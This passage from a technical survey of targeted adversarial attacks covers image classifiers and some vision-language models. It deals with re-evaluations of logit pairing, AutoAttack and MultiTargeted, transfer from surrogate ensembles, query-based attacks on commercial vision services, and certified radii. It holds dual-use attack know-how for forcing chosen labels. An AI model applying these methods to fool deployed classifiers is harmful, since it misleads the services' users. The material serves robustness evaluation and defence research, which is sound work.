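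"Adversarial Logit Pairing" assumed an attacker with full access to the network and an L∞ budget of 16/255. It tested eight kinds of attack, all aimed at either a random label or the least likely one, and reported the lowest accuracy under any of them. Inception v3 trained with logit pairing kept 27.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 3.9 per cent for adversarial training alone and 0.7 per cent for ordinary training. The model trained with logit pairing was 72 per cent accurate on unaltered images.

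The attacks took at most ten steps of at most 2/255 each. Eight steps of 2/255 can move a pixel value from its original to the edge of the budget. But PGD starts from a random point, and a value that starts at one edge may need sixteen steps to reach the other, so ten steps are too few even to reach every image the budget allows.

Engstrom and colleagues tested the residual network that Kannan and colleagues had released. Raising the number of steps in the released test code from 20 to 100 significantly reduced accuracy. They then ran their own PGD attack for up to 1,000 steps.

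| | Kannan and colleagues | Engstrom and colleagues, targeted | Engstrom and colleagues, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Inception v3 | Released residual network | Released residual network |
| L∞ budget | 16/255 | 16/255 | 16/255 |
| Steps | Up to 10 | Up to 1,000 | Up to 1,000 |
| Target | Random or least likely | Random | None |
| Correct label | 27.9% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Target label | Not reported | 98.6% | Not applicable |

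The first column and the other two describe different networks. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the new result in private correspondence, but said their figures came from models they had not released. The nearest published claim is probably the 30.2 per cent for ResNet-101, another residual network. The re-evaluation shows that the released network had almost no robustness, even against the random targets the defence was designed for. It doesn't directly test the 27.9 per cent, but the method failed so completely on one network that it needs new evidence before anyone relies on it for another.

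To find out why short attacks had failed, Engstrom and colleagues also plotted the loss around individual images. They found that logit pairing sometimes made the loss surface bumpier and lowered it near the original image. Attacks on the defended network still succeeded but needed more steps. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018), a follow-up, gives the same diagnosis.

The disagreement about targets is separate from the one about steps. Kannan and colleagues justified their targeted tests by citing Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, who had recommended targeted attacks on ImageNet because an untargeted attack may succeed merely by making the classifier mistake one breed of dog for a similar one. Engstrom and colleagues, who include Athalye, reply that the recommendation is about evaluating attacks and doesn't extend to showing that a defence is secure.

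In this case the choice of targets hardly mattered, since the longer attack reduced accuracy to 0.6 per cent with random targets and 0.1 per cent with no target. The number of steps made the difference. But the reply is right as a general rule, as the 86.5 per cent example illustrates. A defender who doesn't care about confusions between breeds can exclude those labels and let the attacker choose freely among the rest. Drawing the target at random restricts the attacker much more, because it leaves no choice at all.

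### Using targets to search for any error

Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to run both targeted and untargeted attacks, and to state which kind they used. The untargeted attack has the easier goal, but running a targeted attack for each wrong label in turn sometimes works better, because the two searches follow different gradients.

Gowal and colleagues give a simple example of how an untargeted search goes wrong. In a version with invented numbers, the attacker can change a single input value by δ, anywhere from −1 to 1, and the two wrong labels have these leads over the correct label:

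a: −1 + 0.5δ  b: −1 − 1.5δ

Label a never gets ahead, since its lead is still −0.5 at δ = 1, but label b does once δ falls below −0.67. An untargeted attack that follows the higher of the two leads moves right from any positive starting point, towards a, and gets stuck at δ = 1. From a negative starting point it moves left and succeeds, so with two random starts it succeeds 75 per cent of the time. An attack that targets a once and b once always succeeds, because b's lead rises to the left wherever the search begins.

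Their MultiTargeted attack applies this idea by using a different target for each restart. It raises the target's logit relative to the correct label's and leaves the other labels out of the objective. Any wrong output counts as a success, so the attack is untargeted in the terms used here, and the targets serve only as search directions.

Gowal and colleagues prove that one restart per wrong label always finds an error if one exists, provided the logits are linear within the budget and the allowed region is convex, as it is for the usual L2 and L∞ limits. Each wrong label's lead over the correct one is then linear, so following its gradient reaches its highest value from any starting point, and an error exists only if at least one lead can become positive. Ordinary PGD has no such guarantee. On a million random linear classifiers with three labels, PGD with two restarts found an error in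 96.16 per cent of the cases where one existed, but in only 92.39 per cent of those where just one wrong label was reachable. This is a problem for testing defences, because a good defence leaves few wrong labels reachable.

Real networks aren't linear, but those trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 are nearly linear close to a given image. On two well-known CIFAR-10 models, PGD reduced accuracy to 44.51 and 53.70 per cent, while MultiTargeted reduced it to 44.05 and 53.07 per cent with the same amount of computation. On the MNIST model, which was far from linear, PGD was slightly more effective.

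The gains are small, but a better search can change how two defences compare. Gowal and colleagues attacked two versions of an ImageNet network, one with extra "denoise" blocks. Its builders had shown that the denoise version was stronger under random targets, and it also did better against ordinary untargeted PGD, but the two versions were level under MultiTargeted.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein built the same idea into AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. The first is untargeted Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss. The second is Auto-PGD with the targeted logit-ratio loss, aimed in turn at the nine wrong labels with the highest scores for the original image. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error and uses the same nine targets. The fourth, Square Attack, is included for classifiers whose gradients are unreliable. AutoAttack counts an image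 as broken if any attempt produces any wrong label.

It matters that an image counts as broken if any attack succeeds on it, because different attacks break different images. If two attacks each break a different half of the images, accuracy is 50 per cent under either attack alone but zero when both are counted. Carlini and colleagues likewise ask researchers to take the best attack for each image before averaging.

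Targeting nine labels usually lowered accuracy more than an untargeted search with five restarts, though MNIST was again the exception. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted version of Auto-PGD reduced accuracy further in 35 of 36 comparisons, by as much as 12.48 percentage points.

Under the full set of attacks, 48 of 49 non-random defences had lower accuracy than their original papers had reported. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 of them and more than 30 for eight. The table shows four CIFAR-10 models tested with a budget of 8/255. They were built by Carmon and colleagues, Wang and Zhang, Zhang and Xu, and Pang and colleagues.

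| Model | Unaltered images | Reported under attack | Untargeted, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, nine targets | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | 89.69% | 62.5% | 61.74% | 59.54% | 59.53% |
| Wang and Zhang | 92.82% | 66.9% | 69.62% | 29.73% | 26.93% |
| Zhang and Xu | 90.25% | 68.7% | 71.40% | 37.54% | 36.45% |
| Pang and colleagues | 93.52% | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

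The models in the second and third rows are more robust than the one in the first according to the reported figures, but less robust than it when evaluated with AutoAttack.

Attacking the nine highest-scoring wrong labels covers every wrong label on CIFAR-10 but only nine of 999 on ImageNet, and a high score doesn't guarantee that a label is near. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024), which bases its choice of targets on an analysis of linear classifiers, shows two ImageNet images for which AutoAttack finds no adversarial example although one exists. The successful target labels had the 18th and 52nd highest scores. We should expect such cases if a low-scoring label's logit can rise quickly as the image changes.

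### The current standard

AutoAttack is still the usual test. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls it the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public leaderboard. RobustBench labels its CIFAR-10 ranking "Untargeted, AutoAttack". *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard at an L∞ budget of 8/255, and 30 ImageNet models at 4/255. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that AutoAttack reduced nearly all classifiers without adversarial training to below 10 per cent accuracy.

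*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) gives recent figures for ImageNet models from RobustBench, measured on 1,000 images at 4/255. The table shows four of them. The paper leaves out some leading models, so the best current scores may be higher.

| Model | Unaltered images | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B (Mo, 2022) | 75.3% | 42.3% | 38.8% |
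| XCiT-S12 (Debenedetti, 2022) | 74.5% | 46.0% | 43.1% |
| WideResNet-50-2 (Chen, 2024) | 69.6% | 48.4% | 42.4% |
| ConvNeXt-S with convolutional stem (Singh, 2023) | 75.0% | 56.1% | 53.6% |

These scores are well above the 27.6 per cent that Croce and Hein measured on ImageNet in 2020 at the same budget. They can't be compared with the 27.9 per cent claimed for logit pairing, because logit pairing was tested at a budget four times as large. The order of the two middle models also depends on the attack. The WideResNet ranks above XCiT-S12 under PGD but below it under AutoAttack.

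A leaderboard score of this kind measures robustness to untargeted attacks. If AutoAttack causes an image to be misclassified, the score doesn't show which other labels an attacker could have forced.

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test, but a defence can make its four attacks fail, whether or not it was built to. *RobustBench*, the paper behind the leaderboard, therefore invites adaptive attacks, which are designed around one particular defence. Carlini and colleagues consider these the most important part of any evaluation. The attack code can also make results unreliable. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn that unverified implementations, mismatched models and unequal computing budgets bias many comparisons, and they offer a benchmark that ranks attack implementations.

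### What a report should state

A reader can interpret a result on chosen labels only if the paper gives the following:

- the exact model, preferably released, and its accuracy on unaltered images;
- the number of images, how the experimenter chose them, and whether the figures include those the classifier already had wrong;
- the budget with its distance measure and pixel scale, or the distribution of smallest changes (with failures counted);
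- the rule for choosing targets, and whether anyone replaced a target after a failure;
- the shares of attempts that ended in the target label, another wrong label and the correct label;
- the loss, step size, number of steps and number of restarts, and what happened when the experimenter doubled the steps;
- for a defence, an untargeted result that keeps any success over several targets, and at least one attack adapted to that defence.

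Claims of general robustness need particular care with the distance measure. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness for leading models attacked under several measures.

A paper can report most of this in a few sentences, as in this invented example: "The classifier labels 760 of 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet images correctly. We attacked those 760 with an L∞ budget of 4/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. We drew one target per image uniformly from the 999 wrong labels and did not replace any targets. PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with 200 steps of 1/255 and ten restarts, produced the target label for 41 per cent, another wrong label for 33 per cent and the correct label for 26 per cent. Doubling the steps raised the share that received the target label to 42 per cent." A reader can work out from this that an untargeted attack would succeed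 on at least 74 per cent of the 760 images, and that accuracy under attack on the full 1,000 is at most about 20 per cent if the images that were already wrong count as errors.

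## Forcing a label without access to the model

An attacker who cannot see a model's parameters cannot compute its gradients. Attackers usually get around this by running a white-box attack on another model, the surrogate, and submitting the resulting image to the model under attack, the victim. If the victim also mislabels the image, the adversarial example has transferred. Making the victim output a chosen label this way is much harder than making it output any wrong label.

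### Why the target label gets lost

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, measured how well untargeted and targeted examples transfer between five ImageNet networks: three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They took 100 images that all five classified correctly and hand-picked a target label for each that was far in meaning from the correct one. They attacked each network and tested the altered images on the other four. Untargeted examples caused errors on 61 to 95 per cent of images on those other networks. Targeted examples always reached their target on the network used to make them, but did so for only 0 to 4 per cent of images on the others. The root-mean-square change was about 23 of the 255 brightness steps, far more than a white-box attack needs, and larger changes didn't help.

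A small example shows how two models can agree on where the source label ends and still disagree about the target. Suppose an attacker can raise two input values by u and v, and that the logits are

surrogate: stop = 4 − u, speed limit = 2 + u, yield = 1 + 2u + 1.5v

victim: stop = 4 − u, speed limit = 2 + 2u, yield = 1 + u + 1.5v.

| Change | Surrogate's logits (stop, speed limit, yield) | Surrogate's output | Victim's logits | Victim's output |
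|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 2, 1 | stop | 4, 2, 1 | stop |
| u = 2 | 2, 4, 5 | yield | 2, 6, 3 | speed limit |
| v = 2.5 | 4, 2, 4.75 | yield | 4, 2, 4.75 | yield |

As u rises, the surrogate stops predicting "stop" at u = 1 and the victim at u = 0.67, so almost any change in u that fools one model also fools the other. But the victim never predicts "yield", however far u rises. On the surrogate, raising u produces "yield" faster than raising v, so an attacker with access only to the surrogate will mostly raise u. Raising v is slower but produces "yield" on both models.

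Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in real networks. Starting from a photograph of an anemone fish, they moved along VGG-16's gradient and a random direction perpendicular to it, and recorded the label that each of five networks gave at every point on the resulting plane. The boundaries around the correct label lined up well across the networks. Along the gradient, the first wrong label was "orange" for all three ResNets. Farther out, the labels differed between networks, even among the ResNets.

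Each network also gave only 9 to 21 different labels on the plane, so at least 979 of the 1,000 labels could not be reached there. This helps explain why an attack that takes a single step in one direction rarely reaches a chosen label, even on the surrogate. The plots cover only one photograph, but they fit the transfer rates for all 100.

### Attacking several surrogates at once

An attacker with several surrogates can look for a change that works on all of them, like the change in v above. Liu and colleagues averaged the target's probability over k models and minimized

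−log(α₁pₜ⁽¹⁾ + … + αₖpₜ⁽ᵏ⁾),

where pₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ is the probability that model i gives the target, and the weights αᵢ add up to 1. (The full objective includes a distance penalty, but they set its weight to zero.) They attacked four networks at a time and tested the result on the fifth.

| Victim | Target reached from one surrogate | Target reached from the other four together |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0–3% | 46% |
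| ResNet-101 | 1–2% | 43% |
| ResNet-152 | 1–4% | 38% |
| VGG-16 | 1–2% | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 1% | 11% |

The ResNets were probably easier to attack because two closely related models were among the surrogates each time. The ensemble attack also changed the images more, by about 30 brightness steps instead of 23. That is unlikely to explain much of the gain, since larger changes hadn't helped attacks that used a single surrogate.

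Averaging probabilities can make an attack look fairly successful when it has barely affected one of the surrogates. If one surrogate gives the target a probability of 0.98 and another gives it 0.02, the average is 0.5. Liu and colleagues' attack reached the target on the surrogates themselves for only 63 to 99 per cent of images. Adding up a separate loss for each model penalizes a low target probability on any one of them more heavily, and in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* this worked at least as well as averaging probabilities or logits.

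### Longer attacks and the logit loss

For several years researchers regarded targeted transfer from a single ImageNet model as extremely difficult. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) argue in *On Success and Simplicity* that much of the difficulty came from stopping the attacks too soon. Untargeted attacks reach their best transfer rate within a few steps, and researchers had limited targeted attacks to similarly few steps, typically 20 or fewer. Zhao and colleagues ran 300 steps, which took about three seconds per image.

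Zhao and colleagues also replaced the cross-entropy loss with the negative of the target's logit, −zₜ, whose slope with respect to that logit is always −1. The slope of cross-entropy is −(1 − pₜ), where pₜ is the surrogate's probability for the target, so it shrinks towards zero as the surrogate becomes sure of the target. If the target is "yield" and the surrogate's logits are 10 for "yield", 4 for "stop" and 3 for "speed limit", then pₜ is 0.997 and the slope is only −0.003. The attack has nearly finished on the surrogate, but the victim's boundaries lie elsewhere, and a larger lead for "yield" might move the image across them too.

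The table shows targeted success rates for some of their pairs of networks, with an L∞ budget of 16 brightness steps.

| Surrogate → victim | Cross-entropy, 20 steps | Cross-entropy, 300 steps | Logit loss, 20 steps | Logit loss, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 26.9% | 42.6% | 29.3% | 72.5% |
| ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | 17.3% | 30.4% | 24.0% | 62.7% |
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | 13.1% | 19.4% | 17.2% | 43.7% |
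| ResNet-50 → Inception v3 | 2.4% | 4.1% | 3.0% | 9.4% |
| Inception v3 → ResNet-50 | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.8% | 2.9% |
| VGG-16 → Inception v3 | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.9% |

The two losses look similar after 20 steps and differ clearly only in longer runs. Short runs can even rank two losses in the wrong order. In an easier test with an ensemble of surrogates, a more elaborate loss called Po+Trip scored higher than cross-entropy after 20 steps (56.8 versus 51.6 per cent) but lower after 100 (84.4 versus 87.7 per cent).

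The fading gradient probably explains only part of the logit loss's advantage. These attacks use only the sign of each gradient entry, so shrinking every entry by the same factor should leave the step unchanged. The two losses' gradients also point in different directions. In the example above, cross-entropy raises "yield" with a relative weight of 1 while lowering "stop" with a weight of 0.73 and "speed limit" with 0.27. The logit loss only raises "yield". Lowering the surrogate's rival labels may not help if the victim has different rivals. That would fit Zhao and colleagues' finding that Carlini and Wagner's loss, which also lowers a rival's logit, transferred consistently worse than the plain logit loss.

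Both losses depended on randomly resizing and padding the image before computing each gradient, which kept the attack from exploiting details peculiar to the surrogate. Of the three transfer techniques combined in the attack, only this one made a substantial difference when used alone.

The choice of networks still mattered more than the choice of loss. The same attack succeeded 72.5 per cent of the time on one pair of networks and 0.9 per cent on another. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the shortcuts between layers in ResNet and DenseNet help attacks built on them transfer to other networks. They also suggest that Inception v3's unusual design makes it hard to fool, but they leave its low rates as an open question.

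### Transfer to easy and hard targets

White-box attacks given enough steps reach hard targets almost as often as easy ones, but they need a larger change to the image. In transfer attacks, the success rate falls steeply as the target gets harder. Zhao and colleagues varied the target's rank among the scores for the original image, from 2nd to 1,000th (the least likely label). Gao, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment*, did the same for attacks made on DenseNet-121 and tested on ResNet-50.

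| Attack | 2nd | 10th | 500th | 1,000th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, cross-entropy | 89.9% | 76.7% | 43.1% | 25.1% |
| Zhao and colleagues, logit loss | 83.8% | 81.3% | 71.0% | 52.8% |
| Gao and colleagues, sign steps with momentum | 52.8% | 23.6% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Gao and colleagues, feature alignment | 38.0% | 21.1% | 5.1% | 1.7% |

In both studies, the attack that does best on the runner-up label does worst on the least likely one. An experimenter who tested only easy targets would therefore recommend the wrong attack for forcing an arbitrary label. The two studies' absolute rates aren't comparable, because Gao and colleagues took only 20 steps and didn't randomly resize the image.

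Gao and colleagues propose feature alignment, which compares features inside the network instead of its output scores. The method picks an image with the target label and alters the source image until the two have similar feature statistics at an intermediate layer. An earlier method compared features position by position, so a cat on the left of one picture failed to match a cat on the right of another. Feature alignment uses statistics that ignore position, such as each feature's mean and variance.

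They argue against random targets because some labels are much easier to transfer than others, so a random draw makes the results fluctuate. As evidence, they plot success against the layer attacked and report that the randomness has a large effect. But they attacked 5,000 images, and averaging over that many draws removes most of the noise. At a true success rate of 1 per cent, the standard error is about 0.14 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for 100 images. Fluctuations of 0.14 points matter mainly because most of their random-target rates were below 2 per cent, so the differences between layers could be equally small.

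Fixing the target's rank, as Gao and colleagues do, shows how well an attack works at each level of difficulty, but a result for the runner-up is weak evidence about other labels. Another solution is to draw the targets once and have everyone use them. The organizers of a 2017 competition at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, released 1,000 ImageNet-like images with a preset target for each. Zhao and colleagues used these targets for their main tests, so differences between the attacks' results can't come from different draws. But the benchmark covers only one target per image, and researchers who tune their attacks on it may overfit to those 1,000 pairs.

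### From one surrogate to a thousand targets

In 2022, Yang, Dong and colleagues tested a targeted attack on this benchmark in *Boosting Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Hierarchical Generative Networks*. With Inception v3 as the only surrogate, it reached the preset target 29.1 per cent of the time on average over six victim models, with individual rates from 22.9 to 37.4 per cent. The logit attack averaged about 2 per cent in the same test.

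Their method trains a second network, the generator, which takes an image and a target label and outputs a perturbation within the budget. Because it trains on many images, the generator can't rely on the details of any one, and it learns patterns that resemble the target. When Yang and colleagues stretched the perturbations to the full range of pixel values and fed them to three other classifiers without any photograph, the average confidence in the target was 0.35 to 0.46, compared with less than 0.01 for perturbations from an ordinary momentum attack.

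A single generator performs poorly when it has to cover too many labels, so they trained 20, each covering 50 labels that were as different from one another as possible. With a single generator and only eight fixed targets, the average transfer rate over the same six victim models was 51.1 per cent. Transfer rates quoted from this literature should therefore come with the number of targets they cover.

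Inception v3 is a poor surrogate, and better ones could already push the success rate above 29.1 per cent. With four ResNets as surrogates and ten target labels, Zhao and colleagues' logit attack reached the target 99.4 per cent of the time on DenseNet-121 and 97.7 per cent on VGG-16. Halving the perturbation limit only lowered these rates to 92.6 and 87.0 per cent. The chance of transfer can therefore range from nearly certain to nearly zero, depending on how similar the networks are.

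### Using the victim's answers

An attacker who can submit images to the victim and see its scores can use them to improve the next attempt. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* uses the scores to adjust the weights of an ensemble of 20 surrogates. The attack first weights every surrogate equally, makes an adversarial example and submits it. If that fails, it makes and submits two more examples, one with a single surrogate's weight raised slightly and one with it lowered. It keeps the weights that brought the victim closer to the target and moves on to the next surrogate. The search covers only 20 weights instead of every pixel value, so it needs few queries.

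The table shows its test of how the choice of label affects this attack, on 100 images with DenseNet-121 as the victim.

| Target | Victim's average confidence in the target at the start | Targeted success rate | Average queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up | 0.08 | 100% | 1.02 | 2 |
| NeurIPS 2017 preset | 0.0000089 | 100% | 1.64 | 13 |
| Least likely | 0.000000017 | 97% | 2.20 | 15 |

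Three failures in 100 could easily be due to chance, so the success rates alone don't show that the least likely label was harder. The query counts are better evidence of a difference, but the difference is small. The median was one query for all three kinds of target, so at least half of the examples worked on the first attempt, before the victim's scores had guided the attack.

A larger test, on 1,000 images with preset targets, measured success from transfer alone and then with feedback. The first, equally weighted example reached the target on DenseNet-121 for 75.5 per cent of images. Using feedback to adjust the weights raised this to 99.4 per cent, with an average of 1.8 queries. Feedback helped much less when the experimenters instead used Square Attack to search directly over pixel values for the images that had failed at first, which raised the total to only 83.8 per cent with up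 to 500 queries per image.

Using DenseNet-121 as the victim favoured the attack, since two larger DenseNets were among the surrogates. A harder test used victims that return only their top label. The experimenters tuned a sequence of examples on VGG-19 and then submitted it to other networks one example at a time. On five of the six networks, nearly every attack succeeded. On ViT-L/16, a large vision transformer, the success rate rose from 18 per cent with the first example to 63 per cent by the end of the sequence. Only one of the 20 surrogates was a vision transformer.

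### Labels that the attacker's model lacks

So far the surrogate and the victim have had the same labels. A real victim may have labels that the surrogate lacks, and if the target is one of them, the surrogate has no target logit for the attacker to raise. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer*, replace the missing target with a proxy, a surrogate label that the victim tends to confuse with the target. To find one, they submit ordinary images from each of the surrogate's categories to the victim and record its answers. If the victim labels many lizards "snake", then "lizard" is a candidate proxy for "snake". The attacker then alters the image they want mislabeled so that it looks like a lizard to the surrogate.

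They tested this on networks that each recognize 15 broad categories, with no category in common. The table averages results over six victim networks for an attack that works on the surrogate's intermediate features.

| Target on the victim's list | Proxy on the surrogate's list | Target reached | Any wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large vehicle | Small vehicle | 65.3% | 75.8% |
| Large vehicle | Boat | 2.1% | 59.9% |
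| Snake | Lizard | 56.5% | 69.8% |
| Beetle | Insect | 32.0% | 68.0% |
| Beetle | Spider | 5.7% | 45.9% |

The same target can be easy or almost impossible to reach, depending on the proxy. With "boat" as the proxy, the attack caused many errors but produced "large vehicle" half as often as the 4.3 per cent expected if those errors had been spread evenly over the 14 wrong labels. All these proxies had looked promising based on the victim's answers to ordinary images, so strong confusion between two categories doesn't guarantee success. Success also depended on the source label. With "lizard" as the proxy for "snake", the attack succeeded on 84 per cent of monkey pictures and 32 per cent of clothing pictures.

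Inkawhich and colleagues also attacked classifiers of places, with 365 labels, using ImageNet networks as surrogates. They selected 20 pairs of target and proxy, and success ranged from 6.6 per cent for "hot spring" (with "geyser" as the proxy) to 80.8 per cent for "shoe shop". "Shoe shop" is also an ImageNet label, but so is "barn", which worked only 20.9 per cent of the time. "Campsite" isn't an ImageNet label, yet it reached 59.5 per cent with "mountain tent" as the proxy. Because they tested only pairs that looked promising beforehand, the results don't show that an attacker could force every one of the 365 labels. In this setting, an attacker can at most force those for which they find a good proxy.

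A face-verification system compares two photographs and declares a match if their similarity exceeds a threshold. It has no list of labels, so a targeted attack has to make one person's photograph match another's. Yang and colleagues tested this attack using one face-recognition model as the surrogate and four others as victims. When the target was a single person, 52 to 84 per cent of 1,000 source photographs passed as that person.

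### Commercial classifiers with lists of their own

Liu and colleagues tested their targeted examples on Clarifai, a commercial service that returns several descriptive words for each picture. They knew neither its model nor its training data. Its words differed from ImageNet's labels, so they judged by eye whether the answer was close to the target. The answer was close for 18 per cent of the examples made on four networks and 2 per cent of those made on VGG-16 alone. More often, the service returned words unrelated to the true label, for 76 per cent of the first group and 57 per cent of the second.

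The displayed successes show how loose "close to the target" can be. For a pug with the target "sea lion", the classifier returned "sea seal, ocean, head, sea, cute". For a dogsled with the target "rosehip", it returned "cherry, branch, fruit, food, season", and for a viaduct with the target "window screen", it returned "window, wall, old, decoration, design". None of the seven examples has the target's exact name among the five words shown, so requiring an exact match would have made all seven failures, although in most of them the attack had clearly moved the answer toward the target.

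Zhao and colleagues tested 100 images on Google Cloud Vision, which returns up to ten labels, each with a confidence of at least 50 per cent. They counted an attack as successful if the target label, or one with a similar meaning, appeared anywhere on the list. The logit attack succeeded for 18 per cent of images, compared with 7 per cent for cross-entropy. As an untargeted attack, where success meant that the correct label was missing from the list, it succeeded for 51 per cent. With 100 images, the margin of error on the 18 per cent is roughly 7 to 9 percentage points either way.

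*Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* reports a 91 per cent success rate against the same service, but it counted any change to the top label as a success and ran no targeted test there. An attack that moves the correct label from first to second place succeeds by that measure but fails by Zhao and colleagues' untargeted one. The difference between 91 and 51 per cent therefore comes partly from the scoring, and neither figure measures how often an attacker could force a chosen label.

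### When the victim answers in text

Scoring is even harder when the model answers in sentences. An experimenter can search the answer for keywords, or have a person or another model judge whether it describes the target.

Keyword matching takes little compute and is repeatable, but it wrongly rejects some answers and wrongly accepts others. With "sea lion" as the keyword, it rejects "a seal resting on a rock" and accepts "a pug, not a sea lion". Adding synonyms to the list raises the success rate without any change to the attack. The success rate also depends on the question put to the victim model, because "Is there a sea lion in this picture?" supplies the target's name, unlike "What is in this picture?"

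A judge can recognize paraphrases and negations, but it makes mistakes of its own. Suppose the true success rate is s, the judge accepts a share a of real successes, and it wrongly accepts a share b of failures. The measured rate is then

s·a + (1 − s)·b.

With a = 95 per cent and b = 10 per cent, a true success rate of 10 per cent is measured as 18.5 per cent, while a true rate of 90 per cent is measured as 86.5 per cent. A lenient judge therefore inflates the measured success rate most when the attack rarely works, as is common in targeted transfer.

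To estimate b, an experimenter can give the judge the victim's answers to unaltered images, each paired with its target. The Clarifai test includes a rough version of this check. Liu and colleagues used the same source images and targets for the VGG-16 examples as for the ensemble examples, and they accepted only 2 per cent of the VGG-16 examples. If they applied the same standard to both sets, they probably accepted no more than about 2 per cent by mistake, too few to account for the 18 per cent they accepted from the ensemble. But their judgement was subjective, and they don't say whether they knew which attack had produced each answer.

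The same caution applies to the attacks on Granite-Vision and Phi-3.5-Vision described earlier. The gap between those two models is probably too wide to come from scoring alone. But a success rate on a test of meaning isn't equivalent to the same rate on an ImageNet classifier, where a label for the wrong breed of dog counts as a miss.

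## Whether every label can be reached

Even an attacker with full access to a model cannot always force a chosen label. If a program outputs "dog" for every picture, no change to the picture will make it output "cat". Some working models also have labels they never output, and others come with a guarantee that no sufficiently small change to the input alters their answer.

### Labels that a classifier never gives

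The last layer of a network usually computes its logits from a list of numbers h, the features, as

zᵢ = wᵢ·h + bᵢ,

where wᵢ is a list of weights for label i and bᵢ is a constant. Suppose there are two features and four labels, all the constants are 0, and the weights are (1, 0) for label a, (0, 1) for b, (−1, −1) for c and (0.2, 0.2) for d. For any features, and therefore for any picture,

z(d) = 0.4z(a) + 0.4z(b) + 0.2z(c).

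A weighted average can't exceed the largest number in it, so d's score can equal the highest of the other labels' scores but never exceed it. If we plot each label's weights as a point, d lies inside the triangle formed by a, b and c.

*Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) searches public language and translation models for labels that can never score highest. These models choose each piece of text from a vocabulary, so every vocabulary item is a label. A translation model might have 30,000 labels but only about 1,000 features, so one label's weights could easily lie among those of the others.

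Grivas and colleagues' method can prove that a label is impossible, which a failed attack cannot do. It starts with a quick search for features that give the target the highest logit. If that fails, slower linear programming either finds such features or proves that none exist within a wide range. They found impossible labels in 13 of 143 translation models and in none of seven language models. These labels were rare and mostly noise, so they probably don't affect the translations.

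Image classifiers are less likely to have unreachable labels. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features for ImageNet's 1,000 labels, and when there are more features than labels, the last layer can normally give any label the highest score. A label could still be unreachable if no image made the earlier layers produce the features that would give it the highest score.

### Certified radii

A certified radius is a distance from a given image within which a classifier provably gives the same label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, obtain one with a smoothed classifier, which adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of many copies of the image and outputs the label that an ordinary classifier gives them most often.

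Let qᵢ be the probability that a noisy copy gets label i, and let Φ⁻¹ be the function that converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve (0.5 becomes 0, and 0.98 becomes about 2). However irregular the ordinary classifier is, moving the image by an L2 distance d changes Φ⁻¹(qᵢ) by at most d/σ. In the worst case the top label falls by d/σ while a rival rises by d/σ, so the rival cannot catch up before

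d = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(q of the top label) − Φ⁻¹(q of the rival)).

The certified radius is this distance for the runner-up, and the same formula gives a radius for every other target. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the classifier labels noisy copies of a stop sign "stop" 80 per cent of the time, "speed limit" 19 per cent and "yield" 1 per cent. A change must then measure at least 0.43 to force any wrong label and at least 0.79 to force "yield".

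Cohen and colleagues certified the correct label for 49 per cent of ImageNet images at an L2 radius of 0.5, 37 per cent at 1.0 and 12 per cent at 3.0, using more noise for the larger radii. More noise also lowered accuracy on unaltered images, from 67 per cent for the classifier used at 0.5 to 44 per cent for the one used at 3.0. For comparison, Carlini and Wagner needed an average distortion of 0.96 to force a random label on the undefended Inception v3.

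The probabilities have to be estimated from a sample, so a certificate can be wrong. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) gives the usual settings as 100,000 noisy copies per image and a 0.1 per cent chance of a false certificate.

Certificates refute the single-budget claim for these classifiers at any ε below the certified radius, but they don't refute the weaker claim that every label can be reached by some image close to the original. Even an L2 distance of 3.0, spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, changes each value by only about two of the 255 brightness steps. An attacker can make much larger changes before a person sees a different object.

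### When people see the target too

An altered picture stops being an adversarial example once its source label is no longer correct. This can happen in attacks on networks trained on adversarial examples, because fooling them takes larger changes, which can change what people recognize in the picture.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, measured this with pictures from nine broad categories, such as dog, bird and crab. They altered each picture towards each of the eight wrong categories, using either an ordinary ResNet-50 or adversarially trained versions of it. Online participants saw each altered picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of the nine categories.

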